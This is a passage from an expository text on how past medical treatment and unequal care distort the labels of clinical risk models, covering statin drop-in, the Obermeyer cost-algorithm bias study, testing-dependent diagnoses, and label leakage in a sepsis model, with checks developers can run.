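Statins offer a chance to measure the error in a real population. Heart-risk scores such as QRISK look ten years ahead, which leaves plenty of time for treatment drop-in. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, distinguish two risks that a doctor might want for someone who is not taking a statin:

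- the risk if the patient doesn't start now but may start later;
- the risk if the patient doesn't start now or at any point in the ten years.

They argue that prescribing decisions should be based on the second risk. Excluding people who later start statins from the data would not give this risk, because those who remain off statins for years tend to be the ones who stay healthy.

There is also a case for using the first risk. People in England should have their cardiovascular risk reassessed every five years, so the alternative to starting a statin today is often starting one after the next review. But the recorded figures describe this alternative correctly only if later reviews lead to treatment as often, and as soon, as they did in the past.

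The most useful estimate of the error's size comes from *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (Xu, Arnold and colleagues, 2021). The study used English primary care records of 1,678,727 people aged 40 to 85 who had no cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins. About 14% of them started statins over a median of 8.9 years. Xu and colleagues built one set of models that ignored this and another that assumed, based on clinical trials, that statins cut a person's risk by 25% from the day they started them.

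| | Ignoring later statins | Adjusted for later statins |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten-year risk, men aged 65 | 17.3% | 18.5% |
| Average ten-year risk, women aged 65 | 9.91% | 10.4% |
| Men above the 10% treatment threshold | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| Women above the 10% treatment threshold | 33.5% | 34.8% |

For 65-year-old men, the usual kind of score underestimates risk by about 6% of its true value. If the treatment effect is 25%, the formula gives a shortfall of this size when about a quarter of the men take statins throughout.

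Xu and colleagues found that correcting the error would change few treatment decisions. The correction was largest for people in their sixties, who were the most likely to start statins, but many of them were already above the 10% risk threshold because of their age. Some younger people did cross it. Among men aged 50, the corrected model raised the predicted risk above 10% for 55 of the 1,299 who, by the researchers' estimate, would have had a cardiovascular event without statins, and for 59 of the 1,817 who would not have. The C index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that take time to occur, rose only from 0.739 to 0.741 for men.

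These figures may overstate the error. Xu and colleagues applied the full 25% reduction to everyone prescribed a statin, from the prescription until the end of the study, although some people stop taking the drug. They expected the true average effect to be smaller.

Statins are too weak to reverse large differences in risk, but they can shrink them. High cholesterol is a reason to prescribe a statin, so people with high cholesterol account for many of the events that statins prevent. In the models that ignored statins, total cholesterol had a somewhat weaker link with cardiovascular disease than in the models that accounted for them, mainly between ages 60 and 70. This distortion is in the same direction as in the asthma example but far smaller.

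Sperrin and colleagues had earlier found a larger effect in 2,974,812 people aged 25 to 84 from the same database. An ordinary model put 22.6% of them above the 10% threshold. A second model, which reweighted the records to estimate risk without statins, put 26.2% above it. If the second figure is right, the ordinary model misses roughly one in seven of the people who should qualify.

Statins probably don't account for the whole difference. Only 5.7% of these people were counted as starting a statin during follow-up, which averaged about four years. The second model estimated that statins lowered the odds of an event by about 10%, much less than in trials. It also corrected for people who left the database early, which the ordinary model did not, so that correction may explain part of the gap. The smaller figure from Xu and colleagues is the better guide because the models they compared differed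 only in how they handled statins.

Many risk scores include a question about whether a patient already takes blood-pressure drugs. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models commonly make these drugs appear to increase the risk of heart disease, when they actually lower it. A prescription can be a marker of health problems that the other inputs miss, like the vasopressor order in TWICE. A patient who changes the answer from "no" to "yes" to find out what the tablets would do could therefore see their estimated risk go up.

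### When the error is negligible

The formula can also cover a hospital that changes how often it treats a group without stopping altogether. If the share treated changes from $e$ to $e'$, and the benefit stays the same, the group's new risk differs from its recorded risk by

$$(e - e')(r_0 - r_1)$$

The difference is small if treatment was rare and remains rare, if it has little effect, or if doctors will keep giving it as often as before whatever the model predicts. An example of the last case is antibiotics that pneumonia patients receive whether they are treated at home or in hospital.

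In a 2018 paper, Sperrin and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the frequency and strength of treatment matter. Their hypothetical treatment was offered at two points in time and halved the odds of a bad outcome each time a patient received it. With half of the patients on treatment at each point, a model that ignored treatment put only 2.9% of patients above a 40% risk threshold, compared with 29.2% for a model that estimated untreated risk. Excluding patients already on treatment at the start, much as QRISK3's developers did with statins, raised the first model's figure only to 14.9%. The bias was smaller when a fifth of patients received treatment at each point.

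The frequency and benefit of treatment need checking within groups, because the average error can be small even when the error for one group is serious. In the invented hospital, doctors originally admitted only 27% of pneumonia patients, and the average shortfall was about 3 points, but it was 17 points among patients with asthma.

The error in a single analysis can also be small because two effects partly cancel. Zugna and colleagues found little difference between their two prostate cancer models even though surgery was common (42.5% of the men had it). Within five years, 6.8% of the men developed metastases, compared with 7.4% in the simulated population without surgery. The rise was small partly because more of the simulated men died of something else before they could develop metastases.

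That second effect may not be real. In the original data, men who had surgery died of other causes at a rate about 60% lower than men who did not, after adjusting for recorded differences. But surgeons tend to operate on men who are otherwise healthy, and the records may not fully capture how much healthier these men are. If surgery does not protect men from other causes of death, the simulation had too many men dying early and too few developing metastases. The error from ignoring surgery would then be larger than it appeared.

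## When the label is spending or a recorded diagnosis

In the pneumonia and statin examples, treatment may have made patients look safer than they would have been without it. When the label is spending or a recorded diagnosis, too little care can also distort it.

### An algorithm that used cost to find sick patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider.

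Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, as well as the medical records of the patients it scored. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial algorithm.

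The patients received primary care through a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The main comparison covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, grouped by the race they reported to the hospital. All of them had insurance, and their average age was 51.

Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. The developers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolling the patients.

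The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, but the health system wanted to know who would need the most care. Need was itself a proxy for benefit, since health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out this assumption but do not test it.

### Sickness at equal scores

If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally sick on average. Let $R$ be the score and $H$ a measure of the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict. The condition is

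$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

This is a form of calibration, but it compares the score with health instead of with the label. Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same comparison with cost in place of health.

| Comparison | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Average annual cost at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
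| Average annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a standard check of its predictions against actual costs would have revealed no problem. But Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, and worse cholesterol.

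Past care could have distorted this comparison too. The score influenced who entered the programme, which was meant to improve health. If the programme had worked very well, enrolled patients would have been healthier afterwards, making their original scores look too high. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

The gap in sickness arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were similarly sick. The difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and still $1,144 after the researchers matched patients on their specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

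A simple model shows how a spending gap becomes a gap in scores. Suppose a patient in group $g$ has $h_g$ chronic conditions, and the health system spends $c_g$ on each. A perfect prediction of cost is then $c_g h_g$. When a Black and a White patient have the same score, $c_B h_B = c_W h_W$, so

$$\frac{h_B}{h_W} = \frac{c_W}{c_B}$$

If spending per condition is a fifth lower for Black patients, a Black patient needs 25% more conditions to reach the same score. Real spending doesn't rise in proportion to the number of conditions, but the result is close to the 26% found at the threshold. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the inputs included past costs and procedures, which already reflected the difference in care.

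Average spending would not have revealed the gap either, because Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540). They also had far more active illnesses, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20.

It is harder to establish why the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on two kinds of cause. Poorer patients face obstacles to care even when insured, such as distance, transport and jobs they can't leave for an appointment. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust of doctors. One trial randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data can't show how much each cause contributed, but the error in the score is the same regardless.

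### What removing the disparity would change

To measure the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated a different way of filling its places. They compared the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify from 17.7% to 46.5%.

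That figure measures the size of the disparity, not what a better model would achieve, because the swaps were based on the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance. The swaps also counted every chronic condition equally, although the programme might help someone with uncontrolled diabetes more than someone with an underactive thyroid.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected some of the error. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the enrolled patients, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by other rules. About 12% of the whole sample was Black.

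| How the places are filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment looked much like a random draw among patients with similar scores, and the small difference in the share of Black patients could easily be chance. Doctors' decisions after scoring did little to correct for the score's errors, though doctors may have had less freedom than the simulations assume, because enrolment also depended on rules about insurance, clinic and where the patient lived.

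### How this differs from the asthma case

In the usual account of the pneumonia model, patients with asthma looked safe because they received more care than others and it worked. In the care-management data, Black patients looked healthy because they received less care than others. Extra treatment makes a recorded death less likely if it works, but it raises recorded cost whether or not it works.

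Care-management programmes can also distort a cost label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, so a patient who gets a place may have a higher predicted need the following year than an equally sick patient who does not.

The two cases also differ in what it takes to fix them. The main pneumonia database had no outcomes for patients treated at home, whereas the hospital in the cost study already held diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings for many of its patients. The model's developers could have used those records to predict a better measure of need.

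### Training the same model on different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured by how many chronic conditions flared up during the year. They trained each model on a random two-thirds of the sample, without using race, and tested it on the remaining third.

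The table describes the 3% of test patients whom each model scored highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs or conditions in the test set.

| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
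| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict. The researchers stress that the models differed much less in accuracy than in the Black share of the highest-scoring group, which nearly doubled between the model trained on total cost and the one trained on chronic conditions. But the differences in accuracy also matter, because the chronic-conditions model found about 40% more of those conditions than the total-cost model and captured almost as much avoidable cost. A health system that switched from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions one would mainly lose the ability to find patients whose costs were high but hard to avoid.

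The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

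The 84% figure comes from a test on stored data, so the study does not show that the new label changed who received help or made anyone healthier. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still working with the manufacturer on a version for general use. Because the new label included health, some improvement on a measure of health was expected, though its size was not guaranteed.

Even the count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap in sickness was larger than 26%. A count of flare-ups also leaves out those for which the patient didn't seek help.

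### When cost is the right thing to predict

An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know what its members will cost. Spending is therefore the right label for that purpose, and the algorithm predicted it about equally well for Black and White patients. Replacing it with a measure of health would make the insurer's budget less accurate. Similarly, recorded deaths were what the insurer in the pneumonia example needed to predict.

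The case for a cost label is weaker when the score decides who gets help, but there are still reasons to use one. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since one aim of the programmes is to save money and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. Costs are also well measured and easy to find in insurance claims. The choice was normal for the industry, too. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools.

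Even a health system that cares only about saving money should hesitate to use total cost as the label. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing sudden declines that put people in hospital, and they increase some other kinds of spending. A patient who needs a costly drug for life has a high predicted cost, but a nurse's phone calls may not reduce it. Avoidable cost is closer to what the programme could save. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the model trained on total cost, and placed about 50% more Black patients in its highest-scoring group.

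Using one score for two purposes can hide the problem. A finance department may buy a tool to forecast spending, find that it works well, and pass the scores to the team that runs the care programme. The scores still forecast spending accurately, but that team has to identify which patients need care.

### Diagnoses that depend on who was tested

A recorded diagnosis, like a bill, is the product of several decisions, although it seems closer to health. For a stroke to appear in hospital records, a person with symptoms must decide to seek care. A doctor must then suspect a stroke, order a scan and interpret it correctly, and someone must enter the right code. A model trained on the code predicts whether all these events will occur.

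Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data typically have errors in both the label and the features, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the underlying errors. In economics, "moral hazard" means using more of a service because someone else is paying. People who often see doctors will have more illnesses on record and more chances to receive a new diagnosis. A record of cancer screening might therefore predict a stroke diagnosis, even though screening doesn't cause strokes, because people who attend screening also tend to go to hospital when they feel unwell.

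The basic arithmetic is short. Let $D$ be 1 if a patient has the disease, and let $S$ be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is always right, the records contain a diagnosis only when both equal 1, so

$$P(\text{diagnosis} \mid X) = P(S=1 \mid X)\,P(D=1 \mid X, S=1)$$

A group that doctors seldom test will have few recorded diagnoses, whatever its true risk. Training the model only on patients who had the test provides reliable labels but creates a different error, because doctors choose whom to test partly from signs that are missing from the records.

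In the following invented example, two groups of 1,000 emergency patients have the same number of strokes. Doctors test fewer patients in group B, mainly those with obvious signs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have a stroke | 40 | 40 |
| Patients tested | 500 | 250 |
| Strokes found | 36 | 30 |
| Risk if untested patients count as healthy | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Risk among tested patients only | 7.2% | 12.0% |
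| True risk | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A model that counts untested patients as healthy will rate group B as lower risk than group A, while a model trained only on tested patients will rate group B as much higher risk. The true risks are equal, but no one can tell this from the records at the time of the visit, which contain no results for the 500 untested patients in group A or the 750 in group B.

Later events can fill in some of the missing results. A patient who goes home with an undiagnosed stroke may return within days, and doctors can then work out what they missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used this to study emergency care in Florida. They found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Philip and Ozkaya compared doctors' decisions with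 a machine-learning model's estimates of stroke risk to judge how much of the difference in testing came from unequal treatment.

This method can identify a missed stroke only if a hospital later recognises it. Someone who recovers at home or dies without a clear diagnosis may still count as never having had a stroke. If patients whom doctors sent away the first time are less willing to return, the method will undercount strokes among the patients whose strokes doctors were already missing. It also works better for strokes and heart attacks, which tend to become apparent, than for slow diseases such as early kidney failure.

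### Replacing a doctor's grade with the patient's pain

Sometimes the usual label is an expert's judgement, and patients can supply a better one. For example, radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain.

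A model trained to copy radiologists' grades could not help decide between these explanations, because it would learn to miss any damage the grades miss. Researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain the patient reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the network on data from 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295.

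Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Comparing only knees with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the gap. Comparing only knees with the same score from the network reduced it to 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

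Reported pain has many causes outside the knee, so pain alone would be a poor measure of joint damage. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so its score could reflect only what was visible there. An X-ray might also contain information about a patient's race, which a network could use to predict pain. The researchers checked for this and found that the score predicted pain within racial groups too.

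The mix of patients in the training data also made a difference. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The better label therefore helped even without Black patients in the training data, and a more varied set of patients added to the improvement.

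The result could affect who is considered for a knee replacement. The researchers applied a simple rule that required both severe pain and severe disease on the X-ray. Among Black patients' knees, 11% qualified using the radiologist's grade and 22% using the network's score, with the same total number of knees counted as severe.

The study had no data on how those additional patients would fare after surgery, so it is unknown whether they would benefit. The researchers also could not say which features of the X-ray the network was using. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

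Treatment can also affect reported pain, because a person taking strong painkillers may report less pain than the knee would otherwise cause. Black patients in the study were about twice as likely as others to be treated with opioids, so the new label may understate the damage in some of their knees.

### A procedure for choosing a label

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned the lessons of the cost study into instructions for hospitals, insurers and regulators. They distinguish two faults. The first is measuring the right target badly for some groups. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are less accurate in Black patients. The second, which they call label choice bias, is predicting the wrong target.

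Ordinary accuracy checks can find the first fault but not the second, label choice bias. The playbook reports that label choice bias was far more common in its team's work with dozens of organisations. The team specialises in the problem and did not conduct a survey, so its experience is weak evidence of how common the fault is in general.

Their advice and the 2019 experiments together suggest the following procedure.

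1. State the ideal target before looking at the data. Ask the people who use the score what they decide with it, and write down what they would most like to know. In the playbook's worked example, a team describes its tool as a "risk engine" and cannot say what risk it predicts. The answer, one-year cost, is in the developer's promotional material.
2. List the labels that the data could supply. For a care programme, these might be total cost, avoidable cost, flare-ups of chronic disease, or a combination.
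3. Train a model on each label, with the same patients and inputs, and test it on held-out patients.
4. Choose health measures that none of the models learned to predict, such as blood pressure or blood sugar. For each model, check whether people with the same score are equally sick in every group that matters.
5. Adopt the label that comes closest to the ideal target. If none comes close, collect new data or stop using the algorithm.

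The fourth step depends on the quality of its health measures. Blood test results exist only for people who had blood taken, so a group with poor access to care may have few results, and those may come from its sickest members or from the members who seek care most regularly. A survey or a study that tests everyone in a random sample avoids this problem but costs money to run.

An organisation also cannot determine the ideal target from the data. In the cost study, avoidable cost and chronic conditions were both defensible labels for the programme, but they would have selected different people. Obermeyer and colleagues accept in the playbook that the choice of target expresses an organisation's values. They recommend putting a senior manager in charge of a list of all the organisation's algorithms and involving patients in oversight.

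US regulators addressed clinical algorithms a few years after the cost study. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule barring health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". As issued, the rule also required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A separate federal rule completed in late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including their intended use and inputs.

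The developers of the care-management algorithm left race out of its inputs, so a hospital that only checked whether its tools used race would have missed the problem. To find it, the hospital would have had to identify what the algorithm predicted and compare its scores with patients' health.

The choice of groups to compare matters just as much. Black and White patients were an obvious comparison in the cost study because earlier research had found differences in their care. But a hospital that compared only racial groups could miss that a pneumonia model underestimated the risk to patients with asthma. To catch that error, it would need to group patients by the treatment they usually receive.

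## Checking whether past care has distorted the label

Developers can check whether past care has distorted the label before anyone uses their model, often with records the hospital already holds. The first of the four checks below needs no data, and the last is a statistical test. A model can pass all four and still be unsafe, because the records may leave out the treatment that made some patients look safe.

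### Write down the decision and the treatments

The developer first writes down who will use the score, what they will decide with it, and when. The developer then lists every treatment that can begin between the decision and the outcome, and marks those a patient might not get because of the decision.

For the pneumonia model, the decision was whether to treat the patient in hospital or at home, and the outcome was death in hospital within 60 days. Antibiotics, oxygen, close monitoring and intensive care could all begin between the decision and the outcome. Patients can take antibiotics at home, so the recorded benefit of antibiotics barely misleads a doctor making this choice. Intensive care should be marked as a possible source of distortion because a patient at home can't get it.

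The list shows where care could have distorted the label, but not whether it did. Clinicians should help write it, because a programmer may not know that doctors treat some patients as a precaution.

### Count who received each treatment

For each marked treatment, the developer counts how many patients received it after the time of the prediction, grouping them first by feature and then by predicted risk. In the invented hospital described earlier, doctors admitted 90% of patients with asthma and 20% of the others. The model predicted a risk of 7.9% for patients with asthma and 10.6% for the others, so doctors admitted a far larger share of the group it rated safer.

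Doctors usually give more treatment to patients they think are in more danger, so treatment rates should rise with predicted risk. If a group has a low predicted risk but a high treatment rate, either doctors were treating people who didn't need it or the treatment made the group look safe.

A rough calculation can help decide between these explanations. If the treatment cuts risk by a proportion $k$, and doctors gave it to a share $e$ of the group, the earlier formula for recorded risk $m$ rearranges to

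$$r_0 = \frac{m}{1 - ek}$$

Clinical trials may supply a range of plausible values for $k$. The table applies the same value to both groups in the invented hospital.

| Assumed reduction in risk from admission | Untreated risk, asthma | Untreated risk, no asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 21.4% | 12.3% |

Without admission, patients with asthma would still be slightly safer than the others if admission prevents 30% of deaths, but in more danger if it prevents half. A developer can see from this table, but not from the AUC, that the model's ranking depends on how well admission works.

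The counts alone can't show that a treatment worked, and they cover only recorded treatments. The pneumonia researchers could have learned nothing from them about intensive care, which their variables left out. An admission rate of 100% in every group would itself have been a warning.

### How an additive model displays risk

The other two checks need a model whose parts a person can inspect one at a time, such as the generalised additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. For each feature in that model, a developer can plot a curve showing how risk changes with the feature's value. In most neural networks, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single curve can describe it.

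Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average across the training patients is zero. Points above zero raise the predicted risk and points below zero lower it. The average patient has a risk of about 10%, which is −2.2 on the model's log-odds scale. Being under 50 contributes −0.27, so a young patient who is otherwise average has a predicted risk of about 8%. Being 86 contributes +0.35, which gives about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which would raise the average patient's risk to at least about 23%.

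Each feature's curve is the sum of many small decision trees that use only that feature. The fitting procedure repeatedly cycles through the features, adding a tree at each step to correct some of the remaining error. The curves can jump because trees divide patients at cut-offs. Splines, which are smoother curves, tend to blur these jumps, and a spline version of the pneumonia model missed some detail and was less accurate. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled sets of patients and drew the spread as error bars to see which bumps might be noise.

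### Ask clinicians to review each curve

Clinicians then check whether each curve slopes the way they would expect, and the asthma curve clearly does not. Other odd shapes have nothing to do with treatment. For example, the heart rate curve was flat across the normal range, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had coded rates in that range as zero, which meant normal or not measured.

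Reviewing every curve is practical for 56 terms but not for thousands. For their hospital readmission model, which has more than 4,000 terms, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance or showing the ones that matter most for a single patient. An illness that few patients have may rank near the bottom of a list sorted by importance, even if the model is badly wrong about those patients. Terms that lower risk merit particular attention, because that is how the asthma error appeared.

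This check can miss serious errors because it detects only curves that slope the wrong way. In the invented hospital, the model correctly ranked patients with asthma as the higher-risk group but predicted less than half their untreated risk, and clinicians would have approved its curve.

Looking for surprising slopes can also raise false alarms. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated this with simulated patients, for whom they knew the true causes of disease. In their simulation, older people were more likely to have kidney disease. But the model learned only from people in hospital, where the older patients had often come in for other reasons, so among hospital patients the risk of kidney disease was lower at older ages. The model had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, so a reviewer would have been wrong to call the age pattern a mistake,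 at least for use in similar hospitals. A surprising slope is therefore a reason to go back to the treatment counts and check whether those patients received more care.

### Look for drops in risk at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number. The risk from the underlying illness should change gradually as the result gets worse, so a sudden drop in recorded deaths near the round number may be the effect of treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues automated the search for such drops in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). They posted an earlier version in 2022 as *Death by Round Numbers*.

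Researchers found odd patterns in the 1980s pneumonia records. To see how treatment could cause them, they simulated a blood marker that guides treatment. The simulation covered eight cases, combining four assumptions about how treatment changes risk with two about how doctors use the marker's treatment threshold. When doctors followed the threshold strictly, recorded risk could jump suddenly. When they used it as loose guidance, the jump could become a hump, with risk rising and then falling as the marker got worse.

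In a small invented example, treatment cuts risk by 60%. Strict doctors treat everyone whose marker is 5 or higher. Loose doctors treat nobody at 3, everyone at 7 or higher, and a share in between that grows as the marker rises.

| Marker level | Untreated risk | Recorded risk, strict doctors | Recorded risk, loose doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 18% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
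| 5 | 20% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 22% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| 7 | 24% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 26% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In both hospitals, a model would predict lower risk for a patient at level 8 than for one at level 3. Lengerich and colleagues call this pattern paradoxical risk. It occurs when effective treatment lowers the recorded risk of sicker patients below that of healthier patients who did not get the treatment.

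They wrote one test for each shape. The test for jumps takes a step in a feature's curve $f$ and replaces it with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which gives a second curve $\tilde{f}$. It then compares how probable the recorded outcomes $Y$ are under each:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde{f})$$

A large positive $T$ means that the jump explains the deaths better than a gradual change would.

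The test for paradoxical risk uses the slope around each cut-off $t_j$, where $y_j$ is the height of the curve:

$$s_j = \frac{y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}$$

The check uses only the signs of the slopes to find a point where they change from mostly positive to mostly negative, which marks a peak. It skips valleys because the healthy range of many measurements lies in one. Sodium, for example, is dangerous when it is either too low or too high.

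Lengerich and colleagues reported both shapes in the pneumonia records. The clearest paradox involved creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Levels above 5 mg/dL are a sign of advanced kidney failure, yet the model predicted lower risk for patients who had them. For blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, risk rose steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then levelled off.

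Lengerich and colleagues' blood pressure result is harder to interpret. Risk jumped when systolic pressure fell below 80, which they take as a sign that doctors were following a threshold. But if doctors started an effective treatment below 80, risk should have dropped there. The jump may have another cause, such as how the database coded readings.

The evidence is stronger in more recent intensive care records from one American hospital, which included many of the treatments patients received. In three successive versions of the database, the largest covering 76,540 hospital stays, risk rose as sodium climbed above normal, then fell once it passed 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. Doctors also gave water and electrolytes more often once sodium reached about 150. For creatinine, risk peaked between 3 and 5 mg/dL in the newest version, while use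 of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

A fall in risk at the same level where treatment rises is stronger evidence of distortion than either fact alone, but it is not proof. People with long-standing kidney failure can live for years with very high creatinine, while a moderate rise in an intensive care patient may mean that several organs are failing. That difference could produce some of the hump in the creatinine risk curve even if dialysis had no effect. Lengerich and colleagues say that proving a causal link would require prospective studies, and that some jumps may occur because few patients have extreme values.

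The search also can't find a treatment that doctors give equally often at every level of a marker, or an effect tied to a yes-or-no feature, because such a feature has no threshold. In the pneumonia model, a history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%, and someone would have had to review those terms to notice.

### When the features reveal what doctors suspect

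Past care can also affect a model's features. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result partly reflects the doctor's opinion. This helps the model predict deaths, but it doesn't give the doctor new information.

The problem is worse for models meant to give early warning. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and fast treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model can use the recorded order to predict sepsis. That prediction is likely to be correct but too late to be much use. *Evaluation of Sepsis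 Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calls this label leakage.

They tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that doctors had begun to act, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

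| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, only 5% of the model's alerts were correct, about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had started to act before the patient met the formal criteria, so the usual test counted many predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Leaving out predictions made after a blood culture order made the most difference, lowering the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61.

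Part of the fall in AUC may come from the test itself. An earlier cut-off leaves the model less data, which Kamran and colleagues tried to account for in separate analyses. It also leaves less time for a high score to appear in patients with sepsis. Half of them met the criteria within five hours of admission, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed more than three days. A patient's highest score tends to rise with the number of scores recorded, so this difference in time could help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5.

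The developers' own label had a similar fault. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened. The label therefore left out any case that every doctor missed, and the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis.

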